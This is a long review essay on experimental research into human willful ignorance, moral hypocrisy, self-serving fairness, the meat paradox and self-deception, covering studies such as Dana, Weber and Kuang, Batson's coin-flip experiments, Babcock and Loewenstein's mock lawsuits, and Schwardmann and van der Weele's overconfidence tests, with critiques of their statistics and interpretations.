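People sometimes avoid learning how their choices affect others, much as they avoid learning things about themselves. A shopper who never looks up how a factory treats its workers can buy the cheap shirt without feeling unkind. Bénabou and Henkel (2025), in *Identity as Self-Image*, review economic research that treats identity as a set of beliefs about one's own traits and values. They argue that people avoid information, remember selectively and look for excuses because they want to protect these beliefs. Experiments leave little doubt that people act more selfishly when they have an excuse, but it is less clear how many look for one.

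### Leaving the harm hidden

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, had participants choose between two payoffs for themselves and an anonymous stranger. Option A gave the participant $6 and the stranger $1, and option B gave them $5 each. When participants knew these payoffs, 74% chose B.

Other participants knew their own payments but not the stranger's, which depended on which of two equally likely situations they were in.

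| | Decider gets | Stranger gets, if interests conflict | Stranger gets, if interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| Option B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

Participants could click a button to find out for free whether their interests conflicted with the other person's, but 44% didn't. When interests did conflict, only 37% chose the fair option, and everyone who hadn't looked took the $6.

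Someone who doesn't look has no reason to be generous, because either option gives the stranger $3 on average. Someone who looks and then does what is best for the stranger gives up 50 cents on average and raises the stranger's payment from $3 to $5. That is the same ratio as in the open version, where most people gave up $1 to give the stranger $4 more. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

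People might also have avoided the button because it meant extra effort or a delay, or because doing nothing feels less blameworthy than doing something. In a comment on the original study, Larson and Capra (2009) therefore replaced the button with two paper folders, one that revealed the stranger's payments and one that didn't. Everyone had to open one, and even the experimenters didn't know who chose which. Still, 53% chose not to know. When interests conflicted, 22% of those with a choice of folders chose the fair option, compared with 78% of those who knew the payments from the start. But each of these groups had only about nine people, and the reported p-value of 0.028 matches a one-tailed test. A two-tailed test gives 0.057.

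*Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues, combined 22 studies with 6,531 participants. It found that 40% avoided information about how their choice would affect others, and that people made the generous choice 15.6 percentage points less often when they could avoid the information.

Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, compared 14 studies and found that the share of participants who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73%. In one experiment, ignorance fell sharply when people had to choose actively between knowing and not knowing, and fell further when they would learn the payments unless they opted out. In another, it fell when people decided on one screen whether to look and on the next how to divide the money. Studies in Norway, studies with charitable donations and studies of situations that involved trust found no effect.

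*Strategic Ignorance with Third-Party Information Provision* (2023), a research plan, reports pilot studies in which changes in wording or layout moved the share of people who stayed ignorant from almost none to a majority. The team's first full attempt, with 116 pairs, found more selfishness when people could avoid the information, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. They then redesigned the experiment to make ignorance more likely, partly by putting both decisions on one screen. This was sensible because they were studying how bystanders affect people who avoid information, so they needed some participants to avoid it. But if other researchers also adjust their designs until people avoid the information, published averages will overstate how common avoidance is.

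### Excuse, indifference or inattention

Someone who doesn't look may want an excuse, but she may also not care what the stranger gets, or not have thought about the button. Vu and Margarita Leib tried to distinguish these explanations in Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*. People who chose to look were about seven percentage points more likely to be generous than people who were simply told the payments. Vu and Leib argue that the two groups would have behaved alike if confusion, laziness or indifference were the only reasons for not looking.

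This is right about confusion and laziness, provided selfish and generous people are equally prone to them, but not about indifference. Suppose that 60 people in 100 would be generous if told the payments, and that half of the 40 selfish ones don't look because nothing they learned would change their choice. Then 60 of the 80 who look are generous, or 75%, although nobody wanted an excuse.

Indifference alone can't explain why people become more selfish overall, because the people who don't look would have been selfish anyway. But suppose one in five of the remaining 80 also fails to notice the button and takes the larger payment. Then 36 people don't look, and the number who are generous falls from 60 to 48. Indifference and inattention together can therefore produce both main findings even if nobody is looking for an excuse.

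Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, measured how many people fail to look at hidden payments when they don't need an excuse. In one version, the decider's payment went to another stranger, so a decider who wanted to feel fair could look and then choose the fairer option without losing anything. The first three studies used online participants and payments a tenth of the original size, and the fourth used students and the original payments.

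| Share who didn't look | Decider's own money at stake | Only strangers' money at stake | Share of ignorance that self-image could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 67% | 55% | 19% |
| Study 2 | 72% | 55% | 24% |
| Study 3 | 65% | 52% | 22% |
| Study 4 | 62% | 41% | 34% |

Inattention seems to be a bigger reason for avoiding the information than self-image, which apparently didn't motivate most of the people who avoided it. In a version where the decider's own payment never varied, 47% still didn't look, and this fell to 25% when people had to say whether they wanted to look. The 2023 version of *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, with six studies and 6,421 people, reaches the same conclusion. Most of the people who avoided the information weren't indifferent to strangers either. When everyone's interests agreed, more than 90% of people who knew the payments chose the option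 that was better for the other person.

Even the figures in the last column of the table may be too high, because some people may add to the difference between the two versions without wanting an excuse. Someone who would always take the extra ten cents has no use for the information when his own money is at stake, but he may be curious when only strangers' money is.

Grossman and Hua report stronger signs that people stay ignorant in order to excuse selfish choices. People readily look at the information when ignorance no longer gives them an excuse, and some stay ignorant even when it costs them money. But in Exley and Kessler's experiments, about half the people who had no use for an excuse still didn't look, so "readily" seems too strong there.

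### Flipping a coin and ignoring it

People can also appear fair while acting in their own interest. In 1997 Batson, who ran the experiment with young Christians, and several colleagues reported studies of what he called moral hypocrisy. Participants had to assign one task to themselves and another to someone else, who would think the tasks had been assigned by chance. One task offered the chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull and offered nothing. Most participants took the better task, although hardly any thought this was the most moral thing to do.

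In a second experiment, Batson's team gave participants a coin and told them that most people thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance at the good task, for example by flipping a coin. About half of the 20 participants flipped it. Roughly nine in ten took the good task, whether or not they had flipped the coin.

A fair coin would favour at least nine of ten people only about 1% of the time. If half of those who flipped it really won, about four in five of the losers must have ignored the result, flipped again or decided afterwards which side counted. Yet those who flipped thought they had acted more morally than those who didn't.

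Batson and his colleagues later labelled the sides of the coin to make the result unambiguous, but people who flipped it still mostly got the good task. When participants sat in front of a mirror, which makes people more aware of themselves, the flips came out about even. These experiments were small, and some participants may have flipped the coin to impress the experimenter. *Are Proselfs More Deceptive and Hypocritical?* reports that people's moral hypocrisy didn't change with how others would evaluate them, which suggests that they want to look fair to themselves. But the study didn't directly manipulate self-image, so this evidence is indirect.

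Related research on how people cheat for money while thinking themselves honest is in a worse state. In 2021 *PNAS* retracted one of the field's best-known papers after other researchers showed that some of the data were fabricated, and journals have since retracted others.

### What counts as a fair award

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues studied self-serving ideas of fairness in the 1990s. They gave pairs of participants the same 27 pages about a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist demanded $100,000 from the driver who had hit him. One person played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before negotiating, each privately said what settlement would be fair and guessed what the judge had awarded, with a small bonus for a close guess. They bargained over real money. Delay cost both of them money, and if they couldn't agree, the judge's decision applied.

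In 1995 the researchers reported what happened when they changed only the moment at which people learned their roles.

| | Learned role before reading | Learned role after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs' guess minus defendants' guess | $18,555 | $6,936 |
| Pairs that settled | 72% | 94% |

Both groups had the same reason to want a high or low award when they guessed, so the wish alone can't explain the difference. People who knew their side in advance seem to have read the file differently. Little and Nunnari later found the same with people assigned to argue for or against a proposal. The bias also cost the participants money, so they probably weren't exaggerating on purpose.

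A plaintiff who knows he will have to bargain has a practical reason to look for arguments in his own favour. He may then remember mostly those and overestimate the award, even if he judged every argument fairly. In a later experiment, Babcock, Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff asked people to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. That result fits this explanation as well as it fits a motive to believe what suits them.

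Professional negotiators may do something similar. Babcock and her colleagues asked the presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which nearby districts were comparable with their own. On average, the districts the unions listed paid teachers about $700 a year more than those the boards listed. Strikes were more common where the two lists differed more.

### Meat and the minds of animals

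Most people who eat meat dislike the idea of hurting animals, a conflict psychologists call the meat paradox. Buttlar and colleagues illustrate it with Paul, who makes passionate speeches against animal cruelty while eating a steak. He might feel better if he decided that "ethical meat" does animals no real harm, or that cows don't suffer much.

In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) gave people dried beef or dried nuts to eat and then asked them about animals. Those who ate beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general and gave a cow a lower moral status. Eating beef had only an indirect effect on how much they thought a cow could feel.

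Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Mind Meat?*, reported three studies of how people judge animals' minds. In the first, people credited animals with less of a mind if they considered them suitable to eat. In the second, meat eaters credited food animals with less of a mind when reminded that meat involves suffering. In the third, people credited food animals with less of a mind if they expected to eat meat shortly, and denying the animals' minds made them feel less bad.

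The first study doesn't show motivated reasoning, because people may choose to eat the animals they already think are stupid. The second is harder to explain without a motive, since hearing that an animal will be slaughtered is no evidence of how intelligent it is. It might still make people think of the animal as food, which could lower their opinion of its mind even if they felt no discomfort. The third study comes closest to testing dissonance, because it measured discomfort as well as belief.

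In *Revisiting The Motivated Denial Of Mind To Animals Used For Food*, Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the first two studies as a registered report with large samples. Both original hypotheses held up, though some results were weaker than in 2012. The essay experiments have not replicated as well. But the replication didn't include the third study, so it is much stronger evidence that meat eaters attribute less mind to the animals they eat than that they do so to relieve discomfort.

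Meat eaters may also avoid learning about farming. According to Grossman and Hua, a 2025 study by Bénédicte Droz and colleagues had mixed results, and its conclusions depended on details of the design.

### Reminding people of their lapses

A meat eater who feels uncomfortable could also give up meat. In experiments on induced hypocrisy, researchers encourage people to change their conduct by having them speak in favour of a standard they already accept and then reminding them of times they broke it. Students in the 1991 condom study had reported stronger intentions, and in 1994 Jeff Stone, Elliot Aronson and others tested whether the method also changed what students did. They divided 72 sexually active students into four groups. At the end, each student could privately buy cheap condoms with some of the money they had earned.

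| Share who bought condoms | Recalled own lapses | Did not recall lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a speech for condom use | 83% | 33% |
| Gave no speech | 50% | 44% |

Speaking or remembering alone made little difference, but doing both had a large effect. Dissonance theory predicts this, because only students who did both had to face the fact that they didn't practise what they preached. However, each group had 18 students, and the gap between 83% and 50% is not significant by itself.

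A study of water use had less clear results. In 1992 Chris Ann Dickerson, Aronson and colleagues approached women on their way to the showers at a campus swimming pool. Some signed a poster urging people to take shorter showers and answered questions about their own wasteful habits. They then showered for about 220 seconds on average, compared with about 300 seconds for women nobody had approached. But women who only signed the poster or only answered the questions took about 250 seconds, so simply being reminded to save water may explain much of the difference.

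People who feel like hypocrites might simply want to do something good. In 1997 Stone and colleagues tested this by offering some students only the chance to give to a charity for the homeless, and most of them gave. When students could either give or buy condoms, most bought condoms. They apparently preferred to correct their hypocrisy directly, although doing good in another way also seemed to help, as Steele's theory implies.

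In 2019 Daniel Priolo and colleagues combined the results of three decades of experiments on induced hypocrisy and found that it changed both people's intentions and their behavior. Buttlar and colleagues recommend the method as a replacement for the essay experiment because it doesn't depend on making people feel free to refuse. No large replication like the one in 2024 has tested it yet.

Reminding people of their lapses can also backfire. In 1998 Carrie Fried had people speak up for recycling, then publicly linked some of them to their own failures to recycle. Those people came to think recycling mattered less, rather than doing more for it.

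## Whether people deceive themselves, and what purpose it serves

A person who flips a coin to be fair, ignores the result and still thinks she acted fairly seems to have deceived herself. If she did this the way one person deceives another, she both knew and didn't know that the coin had gone against her. Experimenters have tried to show that people can be in this state, without clear success, and a simpler account of self-deception doesn't require it. They have shown more convincingly that people sincerely give reasons they did not act on. One suggestion is that self-deception helps people persuade others, and there is some evidence that people become overconfident when they are about to persuade someone.

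### How someone could fool himself

In *Real Self-Deception*, the philosopher Alfred Mele (1998) describes a static and a dynamic puzzle about self-deception. The static puzzle is about holding contradictory beliefs. A man who lies to his wife knows the truth, and she doesn't. If he lies to himself in the same way, he has to believe something and its opposite at once, which may be impossible. The dynamic puzzle is about intention. A liar usually has a plan that works only if the victim doesn't know about it. Someone who plans to fool himself does know about it, so the plan should fail.

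Mele's answer is that self-deception is usually nothing like lying. His character Sid is fond of a classmate, Roz, who refuses to go out with him and reminds him that she has a boyfriend. Sid decides that she is playing hard to get, and concludes that she loves him. He never believed that she didn't love him, and he never set out to fool himself. His wish affected how he read her behaviour, and he ended up with a false belief. Mele thinks a person has deceived himself if four things are true:

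- His belief is false.
- A wish biased the way he treated the evidence.
- That biased treatment led him to the belief.
- The evidence he has supports the opposite belief more strongly.

Mele claims that the four conditions are enough for self-deception, not that every case meets all of them. On this view, self-deception is motivated reasoning that ends in a false belief.

One of his examples is a 1987 experiment by Kunda in which 75 women and 86 men read that caffeine could cause a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, while men who consumed a lot were no more doubtful than other men. The women who were heavy consumers might have had a reason for doubt, since years of drinking coffee without trouble are slight evidence that it is safe. But in another study, where the danger sounded modest, heavy consumers were as convinced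 as the other women. That suggests that wanting the article to be false contributed to the women's doubts in the first study, and the results don't require that they secretly believed it.

Mele accepts that people can deceive themselves on purpose. He imagines Ike, a forgetful prankster who writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class, knowing that he wasn't. Weeks later, Ike reads the entry and believes it. The deception works only because Ike forgets, and it is very different from Sid's case.

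### Looking for hidden knowledge

Other researchers took the comparison with lying seriously. Gur and Sackeim (1979) argued in *Self-deception* that a self-deceived person holds two contradictory beliefs at once, is unaware of one, and has a motive for being unaware of it.

Many people dislike the sound of their own recorded voice, so Gur and Sackeim played 60 students short recordings of speech and asked whose voice each was. They also measured sweating, which tends to increase when people hear themselves. When students failed to recognise their own voice, they often sweated as if they had recognised it. Gur and Sackeim took the spoken answer and the sweating as evidence of two contradictory beliefs. In a second experiment, they had another 60 students experience either success or failure before the voice test. Those who had failed missed their own voice more often, and those who had succeeded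 made more mistakes about other people's voices.

Sweating isn't a belief, though, and Mele suggests that the body may react to a voice before the listener has formed any belief about it. Gibbins and Douglas (1985), in *Voice recognition and self-deception*, report almost identical results when the voice was not the listener's own, so the skin may be responding to any familiar voice. The second experiment can also be explained without assuming that the students knew whose voice they heard. Students who have just failed may be more reluctant to say "that's me" about any voice, and those who have just succeeded may be more willing.

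Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, gave 38 students a chance to cheat on a medical test. The students first held a forearm in very cold water for as long as they could bear. The researchers then told them that some people are born with a healthier type of heart and live longer. They told some students that people with this heart can stand the cold for longer after exercise, and told others that they can stand it for less time. After a minute on an exercise bike, the students put their arms back in the water. Most now held out for longer or for less time than before, depending on which they had been told was a sign of the healthier heart.

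Keeping an arm in cold water doesn't make the heart healthier. Yet 29 of the 38 participants denied trying to change how long they kept their arm in, and 60% of those 29 thought they had a healthy heart, according to the popular psychology site Exploring Your Mind. The few who admitted trying were less confident in the result, Tversky told the Stanford University News Service.

Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of the students who denied trying to hold out longer believed both that they had tried and that they hadn't. Mele thinks the belief that they hadn't tried is enough to explain the result. The students wanted a healthy heart and knew which result was a good sign, which could make them hold out longer. The same wish could make them think they weren't trying. People often misjudge their own motives, like someone who goes to law school to please her parents but believes she is going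 only because law interests her.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, reply that these students not only misread evidence but produced it, so something in them must have registered both how long they would naturally have lasted and how long they were lasting now. This is a fair point, but a person can register something without believing it. People in a noisy room, for example, raise their voices to match the noise, and most never notice that they are doing it.

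The students may also have been less deceived than they seemed. Some may have lied because they were embarrassed to admit to an experimenter that they had cheated. Others may not have tried to change their times at all. A student who already thinks she is healthy will expect to last longer if she is told that healthy people do, and pain is often easier to bear when one expects to cope with it. In that case her expectation changed her time, without any wish for a good result or hidden effort to get one.

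Whatever the explanation, these students could easily miss what they were doing, because nobody knows exactly how long they can stand cold water. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, tested this idea in four experiments in which people tracked a dot. They argue that people can treat a deliberate act as something that just happened only if the situation is vague enough.

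Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a case that looks more like knowing and not knowing at once. After a stroke, a patient seemed unaware of anything on his left. When researchers asked him whether a target was present, he answered no much faster if there was one on his left than if there was none. He seems to have noticed the target and realised he could stop searching. But we can learn little from one man with brain damage about people who believe what they want to.

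### Saying what one doesn't quite believe

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec think Mele's account also fails to explain why self-deceived people are so touchy. One of them once heard a doctoral student, who had little to show for about six years of work, announce that she would finish her dissertation within a year. When a friend said she would never finish it, she threw her sherry in his face. They argue that someone who was merely over-optimistic wouldn't mind so much. Mele can answer this, because he accepts that a person can believe something while suspecting she may be wrong. But the student may also not have believed what she said, and felt she had to say it anyway.

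Their theory of self-signalling explains how this could happen. Like Bem, they suppose that people can't observe their own deepest beliefs and have to infer them from what they say and do. If the student knows that she always says "I'll finish this year", hearing herself say it again is little comfort. But if she ever said "I won't finish", she would take it as strong evidence that she wouldn't. She keeps making the optimistic claim to avoid that bad news.

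In a test of the theory, 85 students at Princeton University sorted 100 Korean characters into "male-like" and "female-like". The students didn't know Korean, and the right answer was whatever most people in an earlier group had said. In a second round, the students guessed which kind each character would be before they saw it, and then classified it. They earned 2 cents for every correct guess and every correct classification. They could only guess at random, but a student who had guessed "male" and then saw a female-looking character could make the guess seem right by classifying the character as male.

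Suppose a correct classification is worth c to her and a correct guess is worth a, and λ is how much she cares about good news compared with money. If she always confirms her guesses, confirming one teaches her nothing, and she still gives it a 50% chance of being right. Admitting a mistake would cut that to zero. Even if she is sure that the guess was wrong, she will therefore confirm it if

λ × a × 0.5 > c

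If c is 2 cents and a is 10 cents, λ must be above 0.4. This minimum is lower when guesses are more valuable. The experimenters made guesses more valuable for some students by offering a $40 bonus to the three best guessers. The other students competed for the same bonus by classifying accurately.

| Share of trials | Changed first classification to match the guess | Changed first classification although it matched the guess |
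|---|---|---|
| Bonus for classifying | 18.3% | 11.7% |
| Bonus for guessing | 23.4% | 8.6% |

The last column shows how often students changed their minds for no apparent reason. Changes that made a guess look right were more common than this in both groups, by 6.6 percentage points with the bonus for classifying and 14.8 with the bonus for guessing. Carelessness about classifying can't explain the difference, because it would have made both kinds of change more common. Confirming a guess didn't make it more accurate, so these students were risking money to feel successful. But some of them may have misunderstood the rules and thought that their own classification decided whether a guess was right.

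### Reasons people did not act on

People also explain their behaviour wrongly when the mistake doesn't benefit them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

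In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Learning the pair "ocean" and "moon" made students more likely to answer "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Across eight such questions, the word pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. Students could remember the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

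Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by looking for a plausible cause, as an outsider would, rather than by observing the actual one. In one of their tests, students read part of a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Of the students whose version described the baby's messy crib, 86% said the description made the story more moving, but students whose version left it out were just as moved. Students who had not read the description predicted much the same effect, so the readers' reports were no better than an outsider's guess.

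These studies don't show how often people are wrong about themselves in everyday life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected mistakes. Some answers may also have been honest reports of a feeling. The last stockings a woman handled may have felt finer to her, and she would be wrong only about why.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving reasons that can't be right. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when the researchers included swaps that people reported later.

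Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those that did as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Some people mentioned a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, so some trace of that choice remained. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, got similar results with jam and tea. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Politeness may explain why some people in these studies didn't mention a swap they had noticed, but not why anyone would praise a feature of the wrong face.

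These results show that people invent reasons, but not that they do so because they want something to be true. Nobody had much to gain from explaining a choice of stockings in a particular way, and Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose questions with little bearing on people's self-esteem. The participants had to answer, and gave the most plausible reason that occurred to them.

Even a flattering explanation of one's own behaviour may just be a mistake. In experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, people were less likely to help someone in distress if others were present, but insisted that the others had not influenced them. This may not have been an excuse, because people who only heard the experiments described also thought that bystanders would make no difference to themselves or anyone else. To show a motive, researchers would have to change what people want while keeping the real cause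 of their behaviour the same, and see whether their explanations change too. The existing studies do show that people would find it hard to notice if their wishes were shaping their explanations.

### What self-deception might be for

False beliefs can do harm, as when someone who overrates her ability takes a job she can't do, so it isn't obvious why people haven't learned or evolved to be more realistic. Researchers have suggested several benefits that might outweigh the harm, and each implies a different set of circumstances in which people should be most biased.

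| Suggested benefit | People should be most biased when |
|---|---|
| Deceiving others convincingly | They are about to persuade someone |
| Finding arguments to convince others | They are defending their own side |
| Feeling good or staying motivated | Mistakes cost them little |
| Learning from their own instincts and habits | They have acted without thinking |

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in the 1980s that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. Liars can give themselves away with shifty eyes, sweaty palms or a croaky voice, but someone who believes what he is saying has nothing to hide. A later version of the theory, in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011), adds that he is also spared the mental effort of lying. Mele points out that this works better if no part of the speaker still knows the truth, because that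 hidden knowledge might make him sweat, as Gur and Sackeim thought it did their students.

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested the theory in Munich. They gave 288 people an intelligence test in groups of four, then told half of them that they would be interviewed face to face later and could win €15 by convincing an interviewer that they had scored in the top two of their group. Everyone privately estimated their own chance of being in the top two, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers. Accurate estimates would average 50%. People who expected interviews averaged 62.0%, and the rest averaged 57.8%.

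Chance would produce a difference this large almost 5% of the time, and the difference is no longer significant without one very modest person in the second group. But the published version, *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), reports another experiment with 400 people, in which the averages were 60.8% and 54.4% (d = 0.32). Chance would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time.

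The researchers also tested whether confidence helps people persuade. Before the interviews, the people who had been preparing for them got a hint about their result that was right three times out of four, so some became more confident than others who had done equally well. In the interview they could say only one sentence, stating their chance of being in the top two. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the interviewer's estimate by 0.32 points. The figure was still 0.29 after the researchers controlled for the number people stated, so interviewers must also have responded to people's manner.

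Another result fits the theory poorly. The researchers expected real confidence to matter more to interviewers who had first had a short lesson in spotting lies, but the estimated effect was −0.25 (95% confidence interval −0.60 to 0.10). A second team, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), also found that people overestimated themselves more when they expected to have to persuade others, and that their extra confidence made them more persuasive. Their participants looked for information about their performance in a way that made good news more likely.

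Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that self-deception evolved for this purpose, since people can use an ability for something it didn't evolve to do. Egan (2011), in *Self-deception is adaptive in itself*, argues that self-deception may have evolved because it benefits the self-deceiver directly. *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive*, a 2011 commentary on von Hippel and Trivers, notes that people who believe their own stories aren't lying, and that the evidence contradicts the claim that people are good at spotting lies. If listeners rarely notice lies, liars gain little by believing their own. *Understanding self-deception demands a co-evolutionary framework* (2011) adds that listeners should have evolved to resist claims bolstered by self-deception. McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, in *Protesting too much*, object that the theory leaves out how often self-deceivers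 don't quite believe what they say.

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think people evolved to reason mainly to convince others and to judge what others tell them. On this view, it makes sense for a person to look only for arguments on her own side, because whoever disagrees will supply the rest. Williams draws on their work when he compares party supporters to press secretaries. The theory fits the mock lawsuit, in which people who knew their side before reading the file disagreed more about the likely award. It also predicts that people will judge others' arguments more strictly than their own, and reason better when they discuss a question with people who disagree.

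But someone can argue well for a conclusion without believing it. To explain biased beliefs, the theory needs another step, such as people forgetting that they only looked for arguments on one side. This could also have happened in Munich. The announcement mentioned interviews, and the detailed instructions came later, so people may have started thinking of reasons why they had done well. Telling them from the start that they could only state a number would help separate the two theories.

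Economists have suggested that people deceive themselves even when there is no one to persuade. In models by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, people value some beliefs for their own sake or as motivation, and weigh this against the harm of being wrong. Suppose a student values passing an exam at 100 and avoiding the effort of studying at 30. She has a 40% chance of passing if she studies and no chance otherwise, so studying is worth it. But when the moment comes, she counts future rewards at only half their value. The 40 she expects to gain feels like 20, and she doesn't study. If she believes her chance is 70%, the expected gain feels like 35, and she does. But if her real chance is 10%, the same belief leads her to study when it isn't worth the effort.

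These models can also avoid Mele's dynamic puzzle by treating a person as a series of selves, in which an earlier self can keep information from a later one, as Ike did with his diary. They fit Zimmermann's experiment on forgetting bad test results, where the bias was weaker when accuracy paid more, since people should deceive themselves less when mistakes do more harm. They can also explain why some people would pay not to learn their own score privately, which is hard to explain if self-deception serves only to persuade others. However, Schwardmann and van der Weele found no sign that the pleasure of looking forward to a prize made their participants overconfident.

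The psychologist Fiery Cushman argued in 2020 that made-up reasons can be useful without being comforting. People often act from instinct, habit or custom, which can contain information they have never put into words. Someone may take the longer way home because she once felt uneasy on the shorter road, but no longer remember why she does it. If a friend asks, she may say that the longer way is safer. She didn't have that reason in mind when she chose her route, but it may be true, and she can now use it when planning other walks.

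Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones call this a "cold" account because it lacks the motive in their action-based model. The two accounts differ most when people have nothing worth learning from what they did. A person who loses a coin toss, keeps the better task anyway and decides that this was fair learns only that she wanted the better task, so a motive explains her reasoning better. Choice blindness is harder to use as evidence. The swapped photograph is no guide to people's taste, but they think they chose it, and even a useful habit of learning from one's choices would mislead people when someone secretly swaps what they chose.

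Cushman's idea would be easier to judge if researchers trained people in a skill until they used it without thinking, asked them to explain what they were doing, and tested whether those explanations helped them with new problems.
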